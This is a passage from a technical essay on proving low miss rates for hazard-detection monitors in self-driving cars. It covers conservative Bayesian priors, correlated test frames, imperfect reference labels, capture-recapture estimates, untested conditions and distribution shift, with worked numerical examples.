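both versions are at the goal: (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᴬ⁺ᴮ

both are just above the bound: (1 − θ)(1 − b)ᴬ⁺ᴮ

the old one never misses and the new one is just above the bound: (1 − φ)(1 − b)ᴮ

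The confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the confidence is zero.

In the running example, let the old monitor have θ = 0.75 and 20,509 encounters without a miss, so that it has just reached 95%. The new version then needs its own test:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Further encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
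| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 3,200 |
| 95% | 11,200 |
| 90% | 17,300 |
| 80% | 25,400 |

When φ is 80%, the new version needs more encounters than the old one did, despite the old one's clean record, because the calculation gives the new version no θ of its own and uses only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse. An assessor with direct evidence that the new version meets the goal should use that as well. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. After the old version has driven 69 million miles, the new one needs about 19 million if φ is 99% and 170 million if φ is 80%. The calculation also applies when the same car moves to a new city where the roads are probably no harder.

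A longer record for the old version can increase the amount of testing the new version needs. If the old version had handled 200,000 encounters without a miss, the new version at φ = 95% would need about 25,600 encounters instead of 11,200. A monitor at the goal has only a 14% chance of such a record, while one that never misses is certain to achieve it. The record therefore makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and the remaining doubt is that the update made it worse. An assessor who gets this result should probably ask for better evidence about the update before asking for more driving.

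Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old version's distribution of possible miss rates as the prior for a new version is optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old monitor's miss rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻². If the new version is given the same prior, 10,000 encounters without a miss practically rule out the higher rate. But the update may have improved a bad monitor from 10⁻² to only 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is still too high but harder to detect. Such a monitor has a 14% chance of passing the test, so after a pass there would still be a 13% probability that the new version misses too often.

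The error can be large. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure probability averages about 10⁻³ and the new system is certainly no worse. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case average for the new system is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Using the old distribution as the prior gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, about a third as much.

A long run of successful updates doesn't show that the latest one is safe either. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of drivers taking over from the software. After correcting the models for past errors, they estimated the distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for approving a car, because an update that sharply increased the failure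 rate would not affect the forecast until the next failure.

### Where θ comes from

One objection to these shorter tests is that θ is itself unproven. The tests are shorter because the assessor claims prior knowledge, and a developer under pressure has a strong incentive to claim a lot of it. Betschinske and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods offer a measurable way to use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving.

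Track records are the most natural source of evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, developed and verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. For a monitor with a goal of 10⁻⁵, showing with 95% confidence that just one earlier monitor met the goal takes 299,572 encounters without a miss, ten times as many as the test that θ is meant to shorten. Even if 11 earlier monitors had all met it, that would only just support a θ of 75% with 95% confidence. Only a company with large fleets already in service could collect such a record.

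The alternative is to analyze the design, but the history of software is discouraging. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and verification. Zhao, Robu and colleagues say that how to support strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars is an unsolved problem, and Salako and Muhammad list how best to obtain partial priors from different kinds of evidence as an open question.

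The case for conservative Bayesian inference is that a company which puts a monitor on the road is already acting on a belief about its safety, and the method states that belief as a number others can challenge. It can also be used to calculate how strong the belief must be for a given amount of testing. If a team has tested its monitor on only 10,000 encounters without a miss and wants 95% confidence in the limit of 10⁻⁴, it needs a θ of at least 89% for the goal of 10⁻⁵. A regulator can then ask what evidence justifies 89%, and refuse approval if the team has none.

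## When tests are correlated

Suppose a team shows its monitor 30,000 video frames, taken from 100 clips of 300 frames each. Every frame has a hazard in view, and the monitor raises an alarm on every one. If the frames were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁴, since a zero-miss test needs 29,956 encounters. But at ten frames per second, each clip shows one lorry in the same light for 30 seconds, so a monitor that flags one frame will probably flag the next.

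### What 30,000 frames are worth

The within-clip correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one clip are. If ρ is 0, two frames from the same clip are no more alike than two from different clips. If ρ is 1, the monitor misses either every frame of a clip or none. Each frame shares some of its random variation with the other k − 1 frames in its clip, which inflates the variance of the observed miss rate by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

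design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would carry the same amount of information. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5, so the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 199 independent ones. They support the claim that the miss rate is at most 1.5%, which is 150 times the limit.

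| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 7,519 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 31 | 971 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 150.5 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 3.0% |

A simple case leads to the same 1.5%. Suppose a few clips are hard. The monitor misses each frame of a hard clip with probability one half and never misses a frame of any other clip. Then ρ is about 0.5. A hard clip of 300 frames is almost certain to contain a miss, so a clean test means none of the 100 clips was hard. The upper bound on the share of hard clips is therefore 3%, and since the monitor misses half the frames in those, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.5%.

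Taking more frames from the same clips hardly helps. With ρ = 0.5 and 3,000 frames per clip, the team's 300,000 frames would give only as much information as 200 independent frames, or one frame from each of 200 separate clips.

### Why clips are the safer count

The team can't tell from a test with no misses which row of the table applies, because estimating ρ requires seeing whether misses cluster in particular clips. The team could instead measure how closely the monitor's scores agree from frame to frame, but ordinary scores may behave differently from the rare ones that lead to a miss.

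Counting each clip as one test avoids the problem. This amounts to assuming ρ = 1, so the 3% bound holds for any value of ρ, provided the clips are independent of each other. The bound is twice as high as necessary if ρ is 0.5 and 74 times as high if ρ is 0.01, but the team has no way of knowing from the test how much too high it is. Showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ by counting clips takes 29,956 of them, or about 250 hours of hazards at 30 seconds each, compared with 50 minutes for the original 100 clips.

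A clip is also closer to a hazard encounter than a frame is. A monitor that stayed silent for the first ten frames of every clip and then raised the alarm would be right on 97% of frames, yet it could be too late every time. *The missing link* (2021) addresses a similar problem in a safety argument for perception software. The software processes single frames, but the danger comes from a sequence of errors. For example, repeated errors in an oncoming car's position can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a hazardous left turn. The safety argument therefore needs a formula that links the probability of an error in a single frame to the probability of a dangerous sequence.

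*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another. Detecting the lead car more often reduced collisions, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more than the detection rate. Two systems with the same error rate per frame can therefore differ in safety if one makes scattered errors and the other makes consecutive ones.

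### Drives, cities and software versions

Clips can be correlated too. If the 100 clips come from ten drives, a dirty lens or a low sun may have affected every clip from one drive. It is then safest to count the clips as ten tests, and ten tests without a miss only support a miss rate of at most 26%. If all the drives took place in one city, even a large number of them can't show how the miss rate varies between cities.

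*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) describes several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs on which a program fails often lie close together, so a system that moves gradually from one situation to the next can stay among them for a while. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory and make another failure more likely, or conditions may keep getting worse, as they do for an aircraft flying into a storm.

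A software version that runs on a whole fleet is a different kind of common cause, because every car shares its faults. One release gave 3,067 Waymo cars the same error with school buses. If the claim concerns only that version, encounters by different cars can count separately. But however many cars run it, their combined record is only one example of what the developer's next version might be like.

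### Many variations of one scenario

Simulation makes it easy to produce thousands of tests that are nearly the same. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DoppelTest, a tool that puts several cars with the same driving software on one road. Of the 330 scenarios it generated, 52 ended in accidents, but only 4 of those were distinct. The other 48 repeated those 4, differing only in objects that had no effect on how the car should drive.

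This count covers only the accidents, and the other 278 scenarios may have been more varied. If they were just as repetitive, the 330 scenarios would amount to about 25 independent ones. With no failures, 330 independent scenarios support an upper limit of 0.9% on the failure rate, but 25 support a limit no lower than 11%.

A later comparison, *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found less repetition with a newer tool, EVITA. DoppelTest produced 30 collisions with Baidu's Apollo driving software, 4 of them unique, while EVITA produced 53, 14 of them unique.

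Software can remove some of the duplicates. *Dynasto* (2026) compares the relative positions and speeds of the two cars just before they collide, and treats two failures as duplicates if these values are close enough. The threshold comes from about 100 scenarios that people had sorted. Cut-ins at slightly different distances can still look like different failures, so *Dynasto* also compares the order of events such as braking and lane changes.

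This is harder to apply to a zero-miss test, because there are no failures to compare. The team has to decide which differences between successful tests affect the monitor. The colour of a parked car doesn't affect planning software that receives only a list of objects, but it may affect a monitor that checks camera images.

Near-duplicate tests can still add information. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that all of them were inconsistent when accelerating. An autopilot could complete a manoeuvre safely from the start but fail when the test began partway through it. Counting a group of variations as one test discards this information, but the resulting bound still holds if the groups are independent.

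### When one miss makes another more likely

The design effect applies only when tests fall into groups. For a sequence of encounters, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the miss rate m and the probability λ that a miss is followed by another miss. If λ equals m, the encounters are independent. If λ is higher than m, they are positively correlated, so misses and successes each tend to come in runs.

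The overall miss rate has to stay the same from one encounter to the next. This determines a, the probability of a miss after a success:

m = mλ + (1 − m)a

a = m(1 − λ) / (1 − m)

In a test without misses, the first encounter is a success and so is each of the n − 1 that follow:

P(no misses) = (1 − m)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−nm(1 − λ))

Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3 / (m(1 − λ)), about 1/(1 − λ) times as many encounters as a test with independent encounters needs. At λ = 0.9, that is ten times as many, or about 300,000 in the running example. Misses then come in runs that average ten in length, so the same miss rate produces only a tenth as many runs. The test needs more encounters because a clean result shows only that no run began.

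Weak correlation lengthens the test only slightly, by 11% at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.99, the test is 100 times as long, and at λ = 1 no test is long enough. For example, suppose 1 car in 10,000 leaves the factory with its monitor wired wrongly, so that it never raises an alarm, while all the others work perfectly. The average miss rate is 10⁻⁴, but a team that tests a single car has a 99.99% chance of seeing no misses, whether it runs ten encounters or ten million.

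### When more clean tests reduce confidence

A clean test doesn't reveal λ any more than it reveals ρ, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor express a doubt instead. As in other uses of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a prior confidence θ that the miss rate is at most an engineering goal ε. The assessor also states φ, the probability that the tests are positively correlated, without saying how strongly. The worst prior then puts all of φ on a monitor just above the limit b, with λ = 1. If φ is at most 1 − θ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the guaranteed confidence after n encounters without a miss is

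θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

Salako and Zhao illustrate this with the values from the running example, θ = 0.75, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴. The table gives the formula's results for several values of φ.

| Doubt φ | Highest confidence | Encounters at the peak | After 200,000 encounters | After 1 million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 77,100 | 99% | 3% |
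| 1% | 97.5% | 53,800 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 35,800 | 67% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 83.9% | 26,000 | 50% | 0.03% |

In every row, clean tests first raise the confidence and then lower it. Early on, they are mainly evidence against a bad monitor with independent encounters, which would probably have missed a hazard by then. Later they are also evidence against a monitor at the goal of 10⁻⁵, which has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through a million encounters without a miss. A monitor with perfectly correlated tests has a 99.99% chance of getting through them, so perfect correlation eventually becomes the best remaining explanation. If φ is above about 2.3%, the confidence never reaches 95%.

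Confidence also falls when the assessor states more than a single goal. In their first paper, Salako and Zhao gave the assessor a complete smooth curve for the miss rate and left only the correlation partly specified. With φ at 5%, confidence was at first close to the result for independent tests, but it then peaked and fell. The two results stayed close for longer when the assessor started with more confidence in the monitor. Salako and Zhao prove that, in this setting, confidence always tends to zero as testing continues if φ is above zero.

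Small doubts can also have a large effect on the bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If φ is 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1 or more. Believing that the tests are negatively correlated, so that failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when no test has failed.

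### Monitors that may be fault-free

The confidence doesn't fall if the monitor may have no faults at all. In that case the goal ε is zero, and a perfect monitor remains a good explanation for a clean record of any length. As the test grows, the confidence rises towards

θ / (θ + φ)

with a negligible correction for b. If θ is 0.7 and φ is 0.1, the limit is 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%. After 29,956 clean encounters the confidence is already 86.4%, so a much longer test would add only about one percentage point. The other 12.5% belongs to a monitor above the limit whose tests all succeed together. To reach 95% with the same θ, the assessor would need φ to be below 3.7%. If φ takes up the whole 30% that θ leaves, testing adds practically nothing and the confidence stays at 70%.

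Salako and Zhao consider it possible for a simple reactor protection system to be fault-free, but not for the machine-learning software in a self-driving car. A perception monitor with its own neural network probably couldn't be fault-free either. A monitor that only checks whether two distance sensors agree might be simple enough, but the assessor would have to define carefully what counts as a fault, since even faultless code can miss a hazard that neither sensor detects.

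### How a miss can help

Perfectly correlated tests are either all successes or all misses, so one miss among many successes rules out λ = 1. The tests may still be strongly correlated, but we would then expect a bad monitor to start another run of misses eventually. Further successes are therefore evidence against the monitor being bad.

The next table compares the guaranteed confidence after no misses with that after one isolated miss between the first and last encounters. It uses θ = 0.75, ε = 10⁻⁵ and φ = 5%, with 10⁻⁶ as the lowest miss rate that the assessor considers possible.

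| Encounters | No misses | One isolated miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 96% |
| 300,000 | 43% | 99% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 56% |

At 30,000 encounters the miss lowers confidence, but by 100,000 it raises it. Salako and Zhao conclude that after a few failures confidence eventually approaches certainty. The last row doesn't support this for a monitor that may be no better than its goal. A monitor that just meets its goal should miss about ten hazards in a million encounters, so a single miss is more likely from a bad monitor with λ = 0.98.

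Failures help only if the assessor has enough prior confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao find that when the failures are isolated and φ is at least as large as θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero however long the test continues. Consecutive failures require more subsequent testing than the same number of isolated failures.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The confidence falls because of a hypothetical monitor that hardly any assessor would believe in. Its miss rate is just above the limit, and a single chance event decides the result of the whole test. Salako and Muhammad accept that worst-case priors are not what the assessor literally believes. As the assessor states more beliefs, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

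An upper limit on λ, the strength of the correlation, can help more than a smaller φ. Suppose that in the running example φ is 5% and the assessor can justify that λ is at most 0.5. The confidence then reaches 95% after about 25,000 encounters, compared with 20,509 if the tests are certainly independent, and it keeps rising. If the assessor can only justify that λ is at most 0.9, the confidence levels off at just under 94%.

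For tests of ordinary length, the pessimism makes little difference when φ is small. With φ at 1%, the running example needs about 24,400 encounters to reach 95% confidence. Confidence peaks at 53,800 encounters and falls below 95% at about 137,000. Past the peak, the team would do better to investigate the correlation than to run more of the same tests.

The doubt is still reasonable because, as Salako and Zhao point out, a long clean record can come from tests that were all easy, or from a generator that never produces the inputs on which the software fails. Li and colleagues describe an easy test in which two cars approach a merge at the same speed. If their distances from the merge differ by more than 10 metres, they can't collide, so the car under test passes even if it never reacts to the other one. Thousands of such passes would provide no evidence that the car can avoid a collision.

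The Klotz model is also limited because it assumes that each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, and that the strength of this dependence never changes. It can't describe misses that return every winter, for example, or a repair that changes the monitor halfway through the test. An assessor who has justified a low λ has therefore not ruled out every kind of correlation.

### Evidence that tests are independent

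The best evidence for a low φ is how the team chose its tests. If the team draws each encounter at random from the operational profile and resets the monitor before each one, the tests are independent by design, and φ only has to cover the possibility that the team made a mistake. Drawing 30,000 times at random from a pool of 100 clips does not make the tests independent, because all the results still depend on which 100 clips are in the pool.

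Encounters from ordinary driving are often far apart. A car in the running example has about three a year, so a set of 29,956 would come from thousands of cars or many years of driving. Such encounters can still share a city, a season or a software version, but they are much less alike than frames from one clip. Staged and simulated encounters need more evidence that they are independent.

To bound λ from above, the team can use an earlier version of the monitor that did miss hazards. If it missed 40 hazards and another miss immediately followed 10 of them, the estimate of λ is 25% and the 95% upper bound is 39%. This result applies to the earlier version, so the team would need a reason to expect the new one to behave similarly.

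The team can also run a weakened copy of the monitor on the same encounters. If the copy misses hazards throughout the set, at least some of the tests are hard enough to reveal a worse monitor. If the copy also misses nothing, the assessor should raise φ.

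## Misses that the test cannot reveal

A monitor may still miss hazards even if a test of 29,956 encounters recorded no misses. Teams judge a monitor's alarms against a reference truth, an independent record of what happened, which can itself overlook hazards. The monitor may also fail in conditions that the test didn't include. More tests of the same kind reveal only some of these hidden misses.

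### When reviewers overlook some misses

Suppose people review the recordings and notice each miss with probability c. They record misses at a rate of cm instead of the true rate m, so the chance that they record none in n encounters is (1 − cm)ⁿ. Strigini and Littlewood give this correction for what software testers call an imperfect oracle, a fallible way of deciding whether a test succeeded. Setting (1 − cm)ⁿ to 0.05 gives an upper bound on m of about 3/(nc).

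| Share of misses that reviewers notice | Encounters without a recorded miss, for 10⁻⁴ at 95% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29,956 |
| 80% | 37,446 |
| 50% | 59,914 |
| 10% | 299,572 |

If reviewers overlook a fifth of the misses, the test has to be only 25% longer. To measure c, the share of misses that reviewers notice, the team can mix recordings of known misses into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers notice 45 out of 50, the estimate of c is 90% and its 95% lower bound is 80%. The bound on c and the test's bound on the miss rate could each be wrong, so the team needs 97.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the result.

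The known misses also have to be as hard to notice as the unknown ones. They probably aren't, because somebody has already noticed them.

### A reference with the same blind spot

The correction assumes that every miss has the same chance of being noticed. This assumption fails if a team labels its recordings with a camera network similar to the one in the monitor. Suppose 1 hazard encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, where neither network detects anything. Among 30,000 encounters, 30 are in fog and the monitor misses all of them. The reference contains no hazard at those moments, so the monitor appears to be right not to raise an alarm. The team counts 29,970 encounters without a miss and reports an upper bound just under 10⁻⁴, but the true miss rate is 10⁻³. With 100 times as many encounters, the reported bound would fall to 10⁻⁶ and the true rate would still be 10⁻³.

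If the reference omits a share u of hazard encounters, in the worst case the monitor missed all of them, and the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 3/n + u. Showing a miss rate below 10⁻⁴ therefore requires a reference that omits fewer than 1 hazard in 10,000, or evidence that its omissions are unrelated to the monitor's misses.

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the most common reference is perhaps a set of labels that people add to data from the sensors under test. These labels can reveal software errors, but they can't independently check the sensor hardware or its mounting position. If glare hides a lorry in the image, the person labelling it can't mark the lorry either. Extra sensors on the same car can check the hardware, but they can't detect an obstacle hidden behind another vehicle.

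*Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) investigates whether a high-precision lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could replace human labels. Lidar suits the running example because it emits its own light and still works at dusk, when the camera misses the parked car. It is a weaker reference in fog, which also scatters laser light.

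### Labelling errors at 1 in 10,000

A reference can also contain hazards that never existed. If 1 entry in 1,000 is false, a list of 30,000 hazards has 30 false entries. A monitor that correctly raises no alarm for these will appear to have missed all 30, in addition to about three real misses if its miss rate is at the limit of 10⁻⁴. Checking about 33 apparent misses by hand takes little time. But a team that rechecks only these can only lower the count, because the misses that the test overlooked are among the cases the team didn't recheck.

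Overlooked misses are in the footage with no alarm and no recorded hazard. In the running example, that is nearly all of the 3 million hours, or about 108 billion frames at ten frames per second. A monitor at the limit misses one hazard per million hours, so reviewing 10,000 hours chosen at random would turn up 0.01 misses on average. Spot checks therefore can't measure overlooked misses this rare, and the team needs another detector to pick out the moments worth reviewing.

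People sometimes disagree about the right label for a case. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call the resulting minimum error the Bayes error. More training cannot remove it, but better data collection can reduce it. If competent reviewers disagree about 1 hazard in 1,000, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 has no definite meaning until the team sets a rule for the disputed cases, which it should do before looking at the monitor's output.

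### Estimating overlooked hazards from two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two hazard detectors. Suppose a lidar finds 27,000 encounters and a thermal camera finds 24,000, of which 21,600 are on both lists. The thermal camera found 80% of the lidar's encounters. If it finds 80% of all encounters, the total is 24,000 / 0.8, or 30,000. In general,

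estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two lists together contain 29,400 different encounters, so about 600, or 2%, are on neither. If the monitor missed all of those 600, its miss rate would be 200 times the limit. Two independent, equally sensitive detectors would each have to find more than 99% of encounters to leave fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters unrecorded.

The estimate depends on the detectors failing independently. If another 300 encounters happened in fog that blocked both detectors, none of the three counts would change, and the estimate would still be 30,000. The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to fail together.

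Defence Research and Development Canada's *A Bayesian approach to estimating detection* applies a related idea to ships. It uses data from several sensors covering the same stretch of sea to estimate how often each sensor detects a ship and how many ships they all missed.

The monitor can serve as one of the detectors. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real hazards that the reference overlooked. If reviewers find 600 such cases among 30,000 justified alarms, the reference contains about 98% of the hazards that the monitor caught, but it may contain a much smaller share of those that the monitor missed.

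### Learning error rates without a reference

With enough sensors, a reference may be unnecessary. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate sensors' reliability solely by comparing their outputs. On synthetic data, the method found the correct reliabilities if it used an adequate model of how the sensors' errors depend on each other. They say the main difficulty is checking that model without a reference.

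*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the model in German. At each moment, a chosen area near the car either contains an object, with probability p, or doesn't. Nobody observes which. Each sensor has one probability of reporting an object that is there and another of reporting one that isn't. For three sensors with independent errors, the probability that all three report an object is

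p × d₁d₂d₃ + (1 − p) × f₁f₂f₃

where d is a sensor's detection probability and f its false-alarm probability. Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of outputs. The eight frequencies must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns. The data are just sufficient to solve for the unknowns, with nothing left over to check whether the errors really are independent. Five sensors supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which leaves some room to model shared errors.

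The method is attractive because ordinary customer cars could supply the data. In Berk and colleagues' example, showing directly that a system makes at most 10⁻⁹ errors per hour takes about 2 billion hours. If the system accepts whatever two of its three sensors agree on, and their errors are independent, each sensor can make up to 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors per hour, which a test of around 1,000 hours can show. This less strict requirement for each sensor also depends on the errors being independent.

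The model's estimates are less exact on real data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared its estimates for five sensors with labelled data and found that they had the right order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) obtained close estimates from data published by Waymo, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. An estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude can't distinguish a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ from one of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

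The statistician Thomas Akkerhuis shows mathematically that the difficulty is inherent, because without a reliable reference, only the random part of a yes-or-no test's errors can be determined well. If a monitor catches a certain kind of hazard only some of the time, its inconsistent results reveal the problem, but if it misses that hazard every time, there is no inconsistency to detect.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) applied a model of this type to cars on sale. Lane-keeping systems show the driver whether they detect the lane markings, so the display acts as a simple monitor. The study compared the display with the confidence of a separate camera system and with the driver's steering, using 37,353 seconds of difficult driving in 13 car models. The model estimated that the markings were hard to detect in 13% of those seconds, and that the display reported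 a problem in only 47% of the hard-to-detect seconds (95% interval 34% to 62%). This reporting rate was 79% for Honda, 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai. In half of the periods when the separate system's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never reported a problem.

With three signals and seven unknowns, the data can't test the assumption that the signals' errors are independent, and there is reason to doubt it. Drivers steer harder on curves, and the separate system's confidence tends to be lower there, so a curve can affect both signals even when the markings are clear. Yang and colleagues point out that the display reported a problem in 45% of all low-confidence seconds, a direct count that doesn't involve steering and nearly matches the 47%. But the close match also means that the separate camera system is effectively the reference. Some apparent misses may be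 moments when only that system had trouble, and the comparison doesn't reveal moments when both systems wrongly treated the markings as clear.

### Conditions that the test leaves out

Even a perfect reference can't reveal misses in conditions that nobody tested. Suppose a team drives only from April to October and never meets snow. If a share w of hazard encounters in later use happens in snow, the overall miss rate is

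m = (1 − w) × miss rate in tested conditions + w × miss rate in snow

The team knows nothing about the miss rate in snow, so to bound the overall miss rate from the test alone, they must assume that the monitor misses every hazard in snow. The bound is then about 3/n + w, which can never be lower than w.

| Share w of untested encounters | Encounters without a miss needed for 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
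| 10⁻⁵ | 33,300 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 59,900 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 299,500 |
| 10⁻⁴ or more | no number is enough |

A share of 10⁻⁴ sounds negligible, but a fleet with 3 million hazard encounters a year would have 300 of them in snow.

The extra term is necessary when a team doesn't draw its tests at random from the whole operational profile, but instead stages scenarios from a catalogue, for example, or reuses recordings from one region. A random sample doesn't need the term. If 1 encounter in 1,000 happened in snow and the monitor always failed there, 30,000 random encounters would include about 30 in snow and almost certainly reveal the problem.

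### Weighting the results by condition

A team can make sure it covers rare conditions through stratified sampling, which means testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how common each condition is in use. If condition i accounts for a share wᵢ of encounters and has a miss rate mᵢ, the overall miss rate is the sum of wᵢ × mᵢ. When no condition produces a miss in testing, the 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate is 3 times the largest wᵢ/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of tests in condition i. This bound assumes the worst case, in which all the misses occur in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its share.

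| Condition | Share of encounters | Tests without a miss | 3 × share / tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 21,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Clear night | 25% | 15,000 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rain, fog or snow | 4.9% | 3,000 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Unusual obstacles | 0.1% | 300 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 39,300 tests in this example support a bound of 10⁻⁴ on the miss rate. Random testing would need only 29,956, but with the extra tests the bound still holds if nights turn out to account for half of all encounters instead of a quarter. The team also learns that the monitor misses at most 1% of unusual obstacles. Random testing would include only about 30 of these obstacles and support a limit of 9.5%.

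Strigini and Littlewood describe a simpler method that sets a separate target for each condition. If the team has 99% confidence in each of four targets, it has at least 96% confidence in all of them together. They call the method very pessimistic. Showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ with 95% overall confidence would take at least 110,000 encounters here, because the method doesn't take into account that all the conditions produced clean results.

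The team has to know which conditions matter before it can weight them. Berk and colleagues used controlled tests on a proving ground to learn how rain, temperature and light affect a sensor, then combined the results with how often each condition occurs. This takes less testing than testing in ordinary driving, but it accounts for interactions between conditions only to a limited extent. It also misses influences that testers haven't thought of or can't measure.

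### How much remains unseen

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of encounters that belong to kinds not yet seen:

unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters

This works because removing a random encounter from the records leaves none of its kind only when that kind occurred exactly once. The share of encounters whose kind occurred only once therefore estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. If a team sorts 30,000 encounters from ordinary driving into kinds and finds 60 that occurred once, about 0.2% of future encounters will be of a new kind. That is 20 times too many for a catalogue of scenarios meant to support 10⁻⁴.

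The formula gives only an estimate. To be 95% confident that the unseen share is at most 10⁻⁴, the team can collect 29,956 fresh encounters at random and check that none is of a new kind. This is the zero-miss test applied to new kinds instead of misses.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts encounters into kinds. It is zero if the only kinds are day and night, and close to 100% if every number plate is a separate kind. The level of detail is useful when the monitor handles all encounters of the same kind about equally well, but nobody can be sure what that level is for a neural network.

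Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, argues that surprises form a heavy tail. Each kind is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that together they remain a substantial risk. Developers can then fix every surprise they find and still make little progress. The table compares two situations that both start with 1 surprise per 1,000 encounters.

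| | 10 kinds, each 1 in 10,000 encounters | 100,000 kinds, each 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen exactly once in 30,000 encounters | 1.5 on average | 30 on average |
| Unseen share after 30,000 encounters | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Encounters needed to halve the unseen share | 6,900 | 69 million |

If there are ten kinds of surprise, fixing each one as it appears removes about 95% of the risk, but if there are 100,000, it removes almost none. Counting the kinds seen only once helps a developer tell which case applies. If that count keeps growing in proportion to the amount of driving, the tail of rare surprises is heavy, and the developer needs a monitor that can handle unfamiliar hazards in general.

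### When the road changes after the test

A test can match the operational profile perfectly and still become outdated. One way to measure the change is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. A miss by a given monitor is one such event, so

miss rate in use ≤ miss rate in the test + total-variation distance

If the total variation distance between the distributions of test and operating conditions is 0.001, that distance must be added to the upper bound on the miss rate. A bound of 10⁻⁴ then rises to 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is 11 times as high. The same correction applies to a guarantee from conformal calibration if later conditions differ from the calibration data.

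In their taxiing simulations, Sinha and colleagues tested a much larger change. They trained the aircraft's camera network on clear mornings, then simulated rain starting after 20 seconds. The network's position estimates got worse immediately, and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway. Rainy conditions barely overlap with clear mornings, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

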